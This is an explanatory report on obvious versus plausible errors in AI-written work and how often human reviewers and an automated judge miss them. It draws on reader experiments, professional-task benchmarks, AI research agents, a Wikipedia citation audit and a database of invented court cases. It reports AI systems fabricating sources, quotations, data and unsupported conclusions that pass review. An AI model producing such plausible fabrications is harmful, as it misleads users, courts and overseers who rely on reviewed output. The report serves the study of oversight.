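# Obvious and plausible AI errors: what human reviewers catch and what they miss

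## The two kinds of error and how to measure what review misses

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, make mistakes in the reports, emails, legal documents and computer code they write. The usual safeguard is for a person to review the output before anyone uses or publishes it, or before a developer rewards it in training. Review works well if most of the mistakes are obvious to any competent reader. But some mistakes read as well as the correct text around them, and a reader with no particular reason to check will let them through. If current systems mostly make mistakes of this kind, reviewers may be removing the trivial errors and approving the rest.

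### Gross and plausible errors

A gross error is a mistake that a competent person recognises on an ordinary reading, without looking anything up. A plausible error is one that a reader finds only by checking a source, running a test, recomputing a figure or drawing on their own knowledge.

*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on how readers overlook wrong words, includes an example in prose. The correct sentence names kryptonite as Superman's only weakness. Büttner also wrote two wrong versions, one with Thatcher in place of Superman and one with Batman. Thatcher is a gross error, while Batman is a plausible one because he is also a comic-book hero with a cape and the sentence reads smoothly with his name in it.

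Suppose someone asks for Python code to average the last seven days' sales. The line `sum(sales[-7:]) * 7` multiplies where it should divide, and a programmer will notice that. The line `sum(sales[-7:-1]) / 7` is also wrong, but it looks right because it divides by seven and seems to cover the seventh-last day through the last. A Python slice leaves out its end point, so the line adds up only six days. The program runs without an error message and returns a figure about a seventh too low, which nobody will notice from the figure alone. A test with sales of 70 every day exposes the mistake, because the average comes out as 60.

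Whether an error is obvious or plausible depends partly on the reader. Someone who has never opened a comic sees nothing odd about Batman and kryptonite, and a programmer who has made mistakes with Python's end points before may spot the missing day at a glance. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay that credits several AI tools as co-authors, Stein argues that users who have no idea what sound work in a field looks like cannot judge an answer and may never learn that anything went wrong. Stein offers no data, but the definition does have to mention a competent person, because even a field's gross errors are plausible to such users.

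Whether a reviewer catches an error depends as much on the available check as on the reviewer. An invented source is a citation to a work or court decision that does not exist. It counts as a plausible error because it usually looks real, with the right sort of authors, year and title, but a single search exposes it in a minute and requires no expertise. An unsupported citation, which attaches a claim to a real source that does not contain it, passes the same search, so the reviewer has to open the source and read it. An omission, where something is missing from the output, is harder still to catch because there is nothing to look up and the reviewer must work out what should be there. Catching a plausible error can therefore take anything from a quick mechanical check to an afternoon of an expert's time. A figure for how many plausible errors reviewers catch means little without a description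 of the checks they made.

### What review leaves behind

Three quantities decide how much good a review does: the number of errors of each kind, the detection rate (the share of errors of a given kind that review catches) and the severity (the harm an error does if nobody catches it). Together they give the residual harm, the harm left after review. For each kind of error, multiply the number by the share missed and by the severity, then add up the kinds:

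residual harm = Σ nₖ × (1 − dₖ) × sₖ

Here nₖ is the number of errors of kind k, dₖ the detection rate for that kind and sₖ its severity.

Suppose a batch of AI output contains 30 gross errors and 70 plausible ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the gross errors and 30% of the plausible ones. They find 27 gross errors and 21 plausible ones, or 48 of the 100. How much of the harm they have removed depends on how harmful a plausible error is compared with a gross one, which catch rates don't measure.

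| Assumption about severity | Harm before review | Harm removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally severe | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Gross errors five times as severe | 220 | 156 | 71% |
| Plausible errors five times as severe | 380 | 132 | 35% |

The reviewers did exactly the same work in all three rows. So the suspicion that review catches what matters least is a claim about severity as well as detection. Establishing it requires showing both that reviewers miss most plausible errors and that plausible errors are more serious than obvious ones.

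Regardless of how severe the errors are, 49 of the 52 that get through review are plausible. Plausible errors made up 70% of the errors before review, but they make up 94% of those that reach the people who rely on reviewed work.

Whether plausible errors are more serious than obvious ones depends on the work. The 2008 commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives a case where they are. If a medical paper misprints a test statistic as 1.70 instead of 1.07, the slip is undesirable but usually doesn't affect the rest of the analysis. If the paper misstates a relative risk (how much likelier an outcome is in one group than in another) by the same amount, someone may later base policy on it. Peer reviewers are unlikely to notice the error, because they seldom have the data or the analysis code. But the most dangerous error in a medical message could also be an obvious one, such as a tenfold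 overdose that any nurse would notice.

Severity is defined as the harm an error does if nobody catches it, which leaves out the chance that someone catches it after review. When a tired reviewer misses a gross error, a second reader often sees it at once. A plausible error that got past the reviewer can get past other readers too, so it may spread much further before someone checks it.

Some studies count whole outputs instead of single errors. They report the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right (some papers call it the human false positive rate). This rate can differ greatly from the share of errors missed. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently, and rejects an output on finding any. The reviewer misses 70% of errors on average, but approves an output with five errors only about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth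 power). If the output has one error, the reviewer approves it 70% of the time. The false approval rate can therefore rise when a model makes fewer errors per output, even if reviewers are just as good at catching each error.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Using the formula on a real system requires the total number of errors, including those nobody found. Records of known errors don't provide this total because they list only the errors somebody caught. In the worked example, the record would contain 27 gross errors and 21 plausible ones. A manager who read it would conclude that 56% of the system's errors were gross, when the true share was 30%, and would probably think review was working well.

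Published corrections have the same defect, because they cover only errors that someone noticed and a journal agreed to correct. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon*, a retrospective review of 127 articles on clinical trials, found 26 correction notices containing 38 errors, of which 6 were major, 20 minor and 12 trivial. These figures don't show that only one in six of all errors in trial reports is major.

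One remedy is to check a sample exhaustively, opening every source and testing every line, and to treat the result as the truth. This takes a lot of work, and it still misses any errors the checkers overlook. Researchers can also plant errors themselves, so that they know what reviewers should find. This gives a clear detection rate, but only for the errors the researchers thought of, at a difficulty they chose.

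The method that takes the least effort needs just two reviewers who work separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A caught 10 of the 15 errors on B's list, or two thirds. If B's list is a fair sample of all the errors, then A's 20 errors are about two thirds of the total, which is therefore about 30. The general rule is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap: 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

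B's list is seldom a fair sample. When some errors are hard for everyone, both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. In the worked example's batch of 100 errors, two reviewers with the same detection rates would each find 48. Both lists would include about 24 gross errors and 6 plausible ones, and the rule would give a total of roughly 75. Together the reviewers would have found about 65 different errors and would believe that ten were left, when the true number was 35. The estimate also leaves out any error that neither reviewer could ever find.

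Research on visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture, provides evidence that misses cluster in this way. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which participants saw the same displays twice. On displays with two unlike targets, they missed the same one both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Some targets were harder to find than others, so a second look helped less than it would have if misses were random.

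The estimate can also be too high. If A checks the arithmetic and B checks the sources, they will find few of the same errors, however many remain. But in most double review, two people read the same text in the same way, so their estimate is usually best treated as a minimum.

### What experiments on human readers had already found

Readers missed plausible errors long before language models wrote any. The best-known example is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, participants read questions one at a time on a computer. Four of the questions were distorted like this one, and the instructions warned that some might be unanswerable. In their summary of the experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*,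 Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report that people who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for participants to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

Their third experiment varied the wrong name. With Nixon in place of Moses, the illusion disappeared. This is close to a direct test of the distinction, since Nixon on the Ark is a gross error and Moses on the Ark is a plausible one. Later accounts disagree about the rate for the Moses version in that experiment. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% again, while the table of past results in Büttner has 35.8%. The same table lists a 1990 Dutch experiment in which readers accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when the relation was looser.

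Perhaps people miss the distortions because they don't care much about trivia questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in four experiments with a total of 914 participants. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them distorted, and every question included an option to say that it could not be answered. Participants still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Excluding questions for which a participant could not afterwards supply the correct name barely changed the second figure.

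In the last two experiments, the researchers paid some participants up to 30 cents for each right answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. Across both experiments, the highest payment reduced "Moses" answers from 8.9 to 7.8 out of 20. The number of correct answers did not measurably rise; participants skipped more questions instead. The researchers estimated that they paid about €4 for each "Moses" answer avoided. An instruction to read carefully, with no payment or penalty attached, seems unlikely to do better.

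Making the text harder to read did seem to help. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either a clear black typeface or a grey script. The question misled 15 of 17 students who read it in the clear type and 8 of 15 who read it in the script. But the script also cut correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. The students had become warier of everything, including true statements. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua and the whale, wrong answers fell similarly, from 47% to 23%. The drop in correct answers to an ordinary question was smaller and could have been due to chance. The samples were small, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little trust, but their direction still matters for AI because language models produce fluent text by default.

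Trivia questions take seconds to answer, and the readers could not look anything up. Peer review of scientific papers is closer to the review of professional AI output, because experts read a long document and have time to think. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomised 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them papers with planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, the experimenters took three articles that a journal had already accepted, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and had between 418 and 522 reviewers assess each one. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and no more than 3.0 in any paper, a detection rate of 29% to 33%.

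Training made only a slight difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later examined ten studies of peer reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

The low share of errors found in the BMJ experiment can understate how often reviewers reach the right verdict. Reviewers who recommended rejection had found more of the errors than those who did not, and a reviewer who has seen one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. Planted errors are apparently not unnaturally hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real trial papers, where nothing had been planted.

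Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were distorted, and the BMJ papers contained fourteen errors each. Real reviewers may check dozens of sound outputs before they find a bad one, and rarity alone makes people miss more. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, observers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also decided much sooner that there was nothing to find when tools were rare.

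An early objection was that the observers had seen the target and merely answered too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last response, and many of the misses went away. This is somewhat reassuring for reviewers who can return to a document before they sign it off. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists later findings of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and calls the effect stubborn.

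The effect also seems to depend on how rare each particular target is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes these as rounds of a game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for text, a reviewer may catch most of a model's common mistakes but miss most of its very rare ones.

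In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in observers when targets are rare. Such research separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity left sensitivity about the same but made people much more reluctant to report a target, with the criterion becoming stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average.

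This fits with the results described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Wolfe and others tried seven manipulations, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

There are reasons to discount the laboratory numbers. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback is rare in real screening work and presumably even rarer for someone approving AI drafts. The analysis also showed signs of publication bias, with the smallest studies reporting the largest effects, and more than half of the qualifying comparisons were left out for lack of reported data. Finally, the participants were looking at pictures. Reading an argument or a block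 of code is a different task, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

If the analogy holds even roughly, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. At the 2005 rates, a reviewer checking a thousand AI outputs would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs were wrong (7%) and 3 if 10 were wrong (30%). Errors would be fifty times rarer in the second case, but missed errors only about twelve times rarer. The better model is still much safer, but its reviewer contributes less to that safety than the detection rate measured when errors were common would suggest.

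### How people judge AI answers

These experiments used text and pictures made by people, whereas *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025) examined how readers assess AI answers. The researchers put 23 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat) in three rounds. Ten questions were about real events, seven were about everyday problems, and six contained traps, such as references to a charter or summit that does not exist. Three evaluators, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, scored the answers in the first two rounds and reported errors in the third. Two analysts then reviewed the answers and the evaluations.

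The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, regardless of how good the references were. They marked a complete answer down for being brief. Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, and LeChat used 386, but the analysts judged that Gemini's extra length did not bring better information. The evaluators also seldom objected to irrelevant material. One task was to plan a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with the dates then moved to mid-May. LeChat recommended three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the trees would probably have finished flowering. A reader could spot that contradiction without checking any outside source, which suggests that a long and orderly answer can keep readers from noticing even a fairly gross error.

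The evaluators also confused separate criteria, such as correctness with depth or relevance with consistency. On one question about a travel schedule, their relevance scores were the lowest, middle and highest possible.

The trap questions produced the clearest plausible errors. LeChat stated that UNESCO had adopted a Charter on AI Education in May 2025 and described its contents. No such charter exists. Gemini described an invented summit in Brussels and cited respectable references on related topics but none on the event itself. When asked about the charter, Gemini correctly said that it did not exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, which the analysts considered speculation. None of the three evaluators reported this.

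The study is weak as measurement. Its three evaluators all belonged to the research team and knew what the experiment was for, which should have made them more alert than ordinary users. Three people are also too few to estimate a rate, and the paper does not give one. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that readers recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent, but they never varied fluency while holding the errors fixed, as Song and Schwarz did with their typefaces. The study's contribution is a description of the cues that readers rely on when they do not check. These cues can also affect how models are trained. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, so raters who reward length and references may get more of both without getting fewer errors.

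## What experts find wrong in professional work done by AI

The most direct evidence on which kind of error dominates comes from studies in which experts graded finished AI work and recorded its faults. In office work and freelance projects, many of the faults would have been obvious to any client. The most damaging faults in scientific papers were harder to see, but the experts grading those papers had already spent months on the same questions.

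### How the graders worked

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested seven AI models on ordinary professional tasks. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these they chose 44 occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished human version. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human versions and explained their preference in writing. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average.

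*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on longer and more visual jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The projects included 3D models, architectural plans, animations and games, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators read the client's brief, looked at the human version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The best AI system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

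Graders in both studies could compare the AI version with a good human one, which most reviewers at work can't do. A missing chart is much easier to notice when the other version contains it, so the graders probably caught more than a manager who saw only the AI draft would.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both collections also consist of well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model that misjudges the purpose of a vague request can produce a polished answer to the wrong question, so these studies may contain fewer plausible errors than everyday work does.

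### Why the AI versions failed

Patwardhan and colleagues automatically grouped the graders' reasons for the models' losses, giving each lost comparison at most one label. The most common reason for Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was failure to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often omitted a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but inaccuracy was not the most common reason for any of them.

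Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations and allowed several labels for each piece of work. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI versions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Because the labels overlap, the share with either an unusable file or an incomplete part could be anywhere from 35.7% to 53.3%.

The table sorts both studies' error categories by this report's definitions, since neither study classified errors by how visible they were. A fault counts as gross if a competent client would notice it on opening the work.

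| Study | Recorded fault | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Formatting | Gross | Visible on the page |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Instructions not followed | Cannot be sorted | Covers both absent files and unused reference data |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Invented data, wrong calculations | Mostly plausible | Usually needs a source or a recalculation |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Corrupted files (17.6%) | Gross | The file is empty or won't open |
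| Mazeika and colleagues | Incomplete work (35.7%) | Mostly gross | Includes an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Poor quality (45.6%) | Cannot be sorted | Covers both childlike drawings and floor plans that differ from the client's sketch |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Inconsistencies (14.8%) | Mostly gross | Includes a house that changes appearance between views |

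The categories that can be sorted lean towards gross errors. But the largest category in each study can't be sorted and could include many plausible errors. Udari Sehwag, who worked on the Remote Labor Index, gives an example in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), an article in the human-resources magazine HRD. An AI system may design a very attractive window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. An evaluator could reasonably file that under poor quality, although nobody would see the fault without checking the measurements.

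A later test by Patwardhan and colleagues suggests that some of the most common gross errors had little effect on graders' preferences. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced had contained black squares. A longer prompt, which told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, eliminated the squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Yet graders' preference for GPT-5's work rose by only five percentage points. The remaining PowerPoint errors may partly explain the small gain, but the black squares evidently decided far fewer than half of the comparisons.

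### How serious the failures were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 versions that had lost to the human ones. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% or so were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23% of cases, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought the AI version was better. In the remaining 48% or so, the AI version was usable but weaker than the human one, so many of the losing versions may have contained no actual mistake.

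The ratings don't show whether the most serious errors were also the hardest to see. The examples of bad work are rambling, irrelevant or incoherent answers, which are obvious errors. But the examples of catastrophic work include both insulting a customer, which anyone would notice, and giving a wrong diagnosis, which may seem plausible.

The ratings also don't measure how much harm each failure would do. There were about nine bad versions for every catastrophic one, so the catastrophic ones would do more harm in total if each was more than nine times as harmful. That seems likely if we compare a wrong diagnosis with a rambling memo. In that case, a reviewer could catch every bad version and still miss most of the harm.

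The researchers estimated how much time AI saves an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. This expert would be about 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. The estimate assumes that the expert recognises every inadequate result, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### What the graders did not record

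The graders' notes, like any record of known errors, are a biased sample. The Remote Labor Index's instructions added to the bias, because evaluators were instructed to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. If a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, they did not need to check its captions. Mazeika and colleagues explain that evaluations were quick because AI work often had "glaring errors that are easy to spot", and they expected evaluations to take longer as the work improved.

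The researchers' audits support the evaluators' verdicts, but don't show that the evaluators' notes were complete. Two of the researchers re-examined AI versions from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. The team also rechecked every AI version that evaluators had accepted. These checks make the 2.5% figure fairly trustworthy.

In GDPval, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's versions as good as or better than the human ones, and the analysis of why AI work lost excludes all of these. If a spreadsheet in this group contained a wrong formula that the grader missed, the error would not appear in the results.

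Appearance may have helped some of these versions win. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and stood out for layout and visual design, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, wrote that neat formatting and strong visuals had probably swayed the graders. That is speculation, and clients have good reasons to value a clear layout. Still, it would fit with the finding in Oliveira and colleagues' study that evaluators took length and references as signs of quality.

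### Errors that only a specialist would see

The study with the most knowledgeable graders is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser and a code editor. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that their human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

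One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data is becoming less accurate on new cases. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers. They scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

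Some of the experts' complaints were about obvious errors. The prose was dense even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more accessible version. The personality paper had no charts of its results in the main text, whereas the original authors' paper had 15. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, which was enough for the conference to reject them without review. Anyone who knew the limit could have spotted this without understanding the research.

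Other errors were plausible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, recognised its method as either an exact copy of one published technique or a fraction of another. A reader who didn't know those techniques would have taken it for a new idea. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how the agent measured traits. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then counted the words typical of that trait in their output. A high score might therefore show only that the models had picked up the vocabulary. The paper described the procedure, but a reader had to think through how the training affected the measurement to see the problem.

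One serious error is hard to classify as obvious or plausible. The agent tested a few signals from inside the table model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal could work. When stated plainly, the conclusion obviously doesn't follow, and a careful non-specialist could object to it. But the claim was buried in a paper that even a specialist found hard to follow. In Nguyen's experience, the tested signals do fail, so someone who reran the experiments could have confirmed the results and still missed the false conclusion.

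The least visible errors in the alarm paper did the most damage. An editor could fix the page count in an afternoon, but the copied method and the unsupported conclusion left almost nothing worth publishing. The personality paper is a weaker example, because Africa gave it his lowest mark for clarity, an obvious fault that also contributed to its rejection.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In fifteen rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. However, detecting the fatal problems did little good because the reviews listed them alongside many minor ones without distinguishing between them. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

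Two papers are too few to establish how often such errors occur. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The team reran the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and found many of the same failures, although that agent found more realistic test data.

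### Newer models fail less visibly

The 2026 updates to the two larger studies report better results, but they don't include a new breakdown of failures by severity or by the Remote Labor Index's categories. The 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the top model matched or beat the human experts in about 74% of comparisons, and that failure to follow instructions was still the main reason for losing. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best success rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives the figure as 16.1%.

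The update includes an example of a plausible error. A client asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image, but it had made it with an image generator. The actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file.

The update also describes an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the work and decides whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of four earlier models' work, in line with human evaluators. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they accepted 8.33%.

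These figures put limits on the judge's false approval rate. For the earlier models, the rate can't have been much above 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of all their work. For GPT-5.5, humans rejected 93.75 of every 100 projects. Even if the judge accepted every project that the humans accepted, it also accepted at least 11.65 of those 93.75, or about 12%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 11% for Opus 4.8. The judge was therefore at least three times as likely to approve failed work from the newer models as from the earlier ones.

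This suggests that failures are becoming harder to see, but the judge is a poor substitute for a person. It can't reliably operate the professional software needed to inspect the files, and its threshold was fitted to the earlier models. Human evaluators still rejected the work. A better test would be whether they needed longer to find the faults, but the update doesn't report evaluation times.

### Counting errors, files or projects

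The same work can seem to have mostly obvious or mostly plausible errors, depending on what researchers count. Suppose a report has six sentences with wrong figures that look reasonable, and it comes with a spreadsheet that won't open. Counting errors gives six plausible ones and one obvious one. Counting files gives one with plausible errors and one with an obvious error. If the client rejects the whole project because the spreadsheet won't open, a researcher who counts rejected projects records one failure with an obvious cause.

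Longer tasks make this difference larger. Suppose each hour of work has a 5% chance of containing a gross error and, independently, a 15% chance of containing a plausible one. Suppose also that graders find every error but blame a gross one whenever there is one. Three quarters of all errors are then plausible, whatever the length of the project, but graders blame gross errors for a larger share of failures as projects get longer.

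| Length of project | Projects with a plausible error | Projects with a gross error | Share of failures blamed on a gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | 5% | 26% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| 30 hours | 99% | 79% | 79% |

The errors are the same in each row, but gross errors seem to cause most of the failures in the longest projects. If graders missed some of the plausible errors, as real graders do, gross errors would seem to cause an even larger share.

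The studies differ on how task length affects success. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, remain hard for AI, while current models can finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. Neither comparison shows how the mix of errors changes with length. The Remote Labor Index, where the average project took a professional 28.9 hours, found a high share of gross faults, but plausible errors could still be more numerous within each project.

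## References that do not exist and references that do not say it

Citation errors are easier to sort than faults in a spreadsheet or a floor plan. Invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim are both plausible errors, but a quick search exposes only the invented sources.

The two best-known collections of these errors differ in which kind is more common. An audit of Wikipedia articles found roughly ten times as many articles with unsupported citations as with invented sources. A database of court decisions records about twice as many invented cases as misrepresented ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how people found the errors.

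### The Wikipedia audit

Wiki Education is a non-profit that brings new editors to Wikipedia, most of them university students who write articles as coursework. In early 2025 its staff noticed more and more text with signs of AI, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's January 2026 post, describes the audit that followed. The staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT launched. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

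Invented sources, the expected problem, appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12). More than two-thirds (about 120) failed verification because their plausible sentences cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

A chatbot can write a sentence that fits the topic and then cite a publication that also fits, without consulting any source. A well-known book on the subject is a likely choice. The book exists, but the sentence did not come from it.

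Most of the edits that Wiki Education later removed had seemed acceptable on a quick review. Staff saw the problem only when they tried to verify the text. They proposed some of the worst articles for deletion, but other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals. Wiki Education attributes the cancellations to differing opinions about generative AI, though some of those editors may have read the articles without opening the sources.

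The audit measures bad sourcing, and a claim that fails verification may still be true. Nobody can tell which claims are false without further research, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how much harm the articles did.

The way Wiki Education chose the articles also limits what the figure means. The detector was more likely to catch someone who pasted chatbot text straight into Wikipedia than someone who rewrote and checked it, so the sample probably overrepresents careless use. The writers were new to Wikipedia, and their chatbots date from 2025 or earlier. Above all, the post gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Long before ChatGPT, students were citing books they had only skimmed. Ordinary carelessness seems an unlikely explanation for articles in which nearly every cited sentence fails, but without a human baseline the audit can't show how much AI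 added to the failure rate.

Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the share of student content flagged as AI had fallen from its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. Wiki Education began training and warning participants during that period. The update doesn't repeat the audit, so it gives no new failure rate. Some of the fall could also come from AI text that the detector misses, which Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure.

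The organisation has also changed its review. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph that the claim summarises. This moves most of the work from the reviewer to the writer, because the reviewer can compare two short passages instead of searching a whole book for a claim.

The audit doesn't show how many of these errors Wikipedia's volunteers would have caught on their own. For a rough comparison, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) describes an experiment in which P. D. Magnus, a philosopher of science, planted 36 false claims in articles about philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, a little more than the share of planted major errors that the BMJ's peer reviewers found. But his claims were small inventions by one person on the Wikipedia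 of 2008, and editors have less reason to check a false claim that cites a respectable book.

### The court-filings database

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting AI errors in court filings. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

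One filing can contain many errors of different kinds. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed and sorted 3,609 such errors.

| Error in the filing | Share of errors | Quickest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% | Look up the citation |
| The case exists but the quotation is false | 20% | Search the opinion for the words |
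| The case exists but the filing misrepresents it | 26% | Read the opinion |

Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports about 1,500 fabricated cases, 750 misrepresentations and 500 false quotations worldwide, which are nearly the same proportions. The counts come from Charlotin's database, so this is weak confirmation.

The most famous entry shows how invented cases can overshadow other errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin's entry lists ten fabricated authorities and one false quotation, but also seven misrepresented authorities.

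### Why people file errors that one search would expose

Looking up a citation almost always exposes an invented case. The detection rate is roughly the chance that a reviewer looks up a citation multiplied by the chance that the lookup works. A reviewer who looks up one citation in five will catch about 20% of invented cases, even if lookups never fail.

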